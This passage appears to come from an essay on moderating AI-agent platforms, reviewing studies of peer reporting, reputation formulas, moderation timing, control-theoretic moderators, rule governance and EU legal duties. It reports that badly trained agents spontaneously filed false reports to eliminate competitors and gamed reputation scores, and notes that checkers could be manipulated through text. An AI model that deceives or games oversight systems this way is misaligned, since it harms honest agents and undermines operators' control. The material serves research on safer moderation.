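Moderators also need to know where to look, and on an agent platform other agents are the most likely witnesses. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents can report each other. They simulated agents that market products on social media, chatbots that compete for users, and fishing companies that share a lake. Half the agents in each simulation were well behaved. The rest were either models trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, or models instructed to win by any means.

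In the simplest version of moderation, any reported agent was removed. The badly trained agents used this to get rid of competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake fishing simulation, the badly trained agents mostly reported truthfully, probably because a competitor that overfishes harms them too.

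Having a small language model check each report first helped, but an agent whose false report failed could file another. Removing any agent whose report failed stopped this, but it also removed honest agents that had made a single mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt's solution is to weight each report by the reporter's record. If an agent has made v reports that the checker confirmed and f that it rejected, its reputation is

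(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the reported agent's suspicion score, and the software runs a check once that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. An agent with three rejected reports and none confirmed has a reputation of 2/6, or 1/3, so it takes reports from two such agents to trigger a check.

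An agent can game this by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten of each, its reputation is still 0.52. A second version therefore makes each false report count for more than the one before:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here k sets how heavily false reports count. The table uses a k of 3.

| Reporter's record | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
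| 3 rejected | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 confirmed, 10 rejected | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 95 confirmed, 5 rejected | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 950 confirmed, 50 rejected | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Ye and Steinhardt tested each arrangement in 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. They scored it by how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than chance. With badly trained agents, removing every reported agent scored 1.33 in the marketing simulation and 1.10 in the chatbot simulation, while the second formula scored 2.76 and 2.39. The second formula came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of them it needed less checking than verifying every report. Removing agents whose reports failed gave less consistent results. It scored 6.83 against chatbots explicitly told to abuse the reporting system, but 0.72, worse than chance, against badly trained chatbots.

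The last row of the table shows a problem that 15-round simulations were too short to reveal. An honest agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports eventually loses nearly all its influence, because the second formula keeps counting every past mistake. A platform meant to run indefinitely would have to drop old mistakes from the record.

The simulations also had no newcomers. If accounts were free, a discredited reporter could return under a new name with a reputation of 2/3. Giving newcomers a lower starting reputation would prevent this, but a single warning from a new agent would then no longer trigger a check. The whole scheme also depends on the checker, which an attacker could try to manipulate through the text it reads.

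### How fast moderators have to act

According to De Marzo and colleagues' figures, comments on a Moltbook post arrive about a tenth as fast after ten hours as after one. If this pattern holds from the first minute to the end of the first day, removing a post after ten minutes prevents about 68% of that day's comments. Removing it after an hour prevents 44%, and after ten hours only 12%. So a moderator who misses the first reply can still prevent much of the harm, at least when the harm grows with the number of readers.

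An audit by Truong and colleagues found that even moderate delays in taking content down from human platforms greatly reduce the benefit. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026), which cites the audit, studies how to predict what a ban will achieve. The usual method deletes the banned users' posts from old data and counts what is left. The paper compares this with a simulation, based on Italian Twitter posts about vaccines, in which the other users can react.

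The usual method, which assumes that everyone else carries on as before, predicted that banning the five worst spreaders of unreliable content would cut that content's share of all activity by 7.5 percentage points. In the live simulation, the cut was 5.9 points. About a fifth of the predicted benefit disappeared because the remaining users shared unreliable content from other sources instead. Estimates of what a quota would have prevented on Moltbook rest on the same assumption and should be treated with the same caution.

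*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated moderators that adjust to the state of the whole platform. The score in the table, where lower is better, measures how far harm, activity and engagement strayed from their targets, plus a penalty for punishments that didn't fit the offence.

| Moderator | Ordinary conditions | Surge of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
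| None | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Removes posts above a fixed level of harm | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Changes that level as total harm changes | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| Matches the penalty to each post | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Predicts how each penalty will affect the platform (better of two versions) | 0.07 | 0.66 |

In ordinary conditions, removing everything above a fixed level was worse than doing nothing, because the combined loss of activity and engagement outweighed the gain in safety. Changing the level over time hardly helped. Having milder penalties available, such as warnings, and taking their side effects into account produced the improvement.

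The best moderators had advantages that real ones lack. They were designed to meet the same targets the researchers used to score them, and they had exact data on how harmful each post was. They were also programs following formulas written in advance, so they don't clearly count as either rules or moderation. The simulated users behaved like people, and agents may respond differently to a warning.

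### Who writes and revises the rules

Someone has to choose the targets, quotas and formulas, and change them when they stop working. On Moltbook, a single owner can do all of this by editing the server's code and the instruction files.

Törnberg uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between everyday rules, rules for changing them, and rules about who has the authority to change them. A posting cap is an everyday rule. Most of the proposals for agent platforms include much more detail about such rules than about who may change them.

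He recommends that people decide what a group of agents is for and which risks are acceptable, then let the agents choose how to pursue those aims. Whoever judges the agents should record each decision with its reasons, and someone independent should be able to overturn it. Responsibility should rest with the operators, because agents are too easy to copy or replace. He also wants platforms to treat each new rule as an experiment, ideally by running similar groups of agents under different rules.

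Törnberg has built some of this into MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that he designed and runs. Agents have to review other papers as well as submit their own. The journal publishes its rules in numbered, machine-readable versions and keeps a public log of decisions. Törnberg reports no results yet and warns that such a system could encourage superficial reviews or collusion.

A public history of the rules would already improve on Moltbook, where researchers had to work out rule changes from archived copies of the instruction files. But readers can trust that history only if whoever keeps it is honest, as the dishonest host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation showed.

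### Legal duties to remove content

Some platforms have to moderate whether or not moderation works better than built-in rules. Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content can lose its protection from liability if it knows something is illegal and doesn't quickly remove or block it. Article 16 requires the company to let anyone report such content and to deal with the reports promptly.

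Quotas, charges and deposits can reduce the number of illegal posts, but when a post is reported, someone still has to read it and decide whether it breaks the law.

Under Article 20, all but small platforms must also give users at least six months to challenge a removal, and may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, so a platform can't leave them entirely to a language model. Douek criticised the six-month period when it was still a draft, telling Hendrix that by then "The world's moved on."

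Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, doubted that any amount of procedure could make messy human behaviour predictable. Detailed procedures can also make moderators act more like software. Grimmelmann made a similar point about companies that turn human review into piecework, which makes the review cheap but inflexible.

The law is less clear about a post that no person wrote or approved. An agent isn't a legal person, but its operator is, so the same duties probably apply. If so, to serve users in Europe, a forum like 1F916, which filters out only near-duplicates, would need someone who could take down illegal posts. A forum that kept its posts on a blockchain couldn't delete them and could only stop showing them on its own site.
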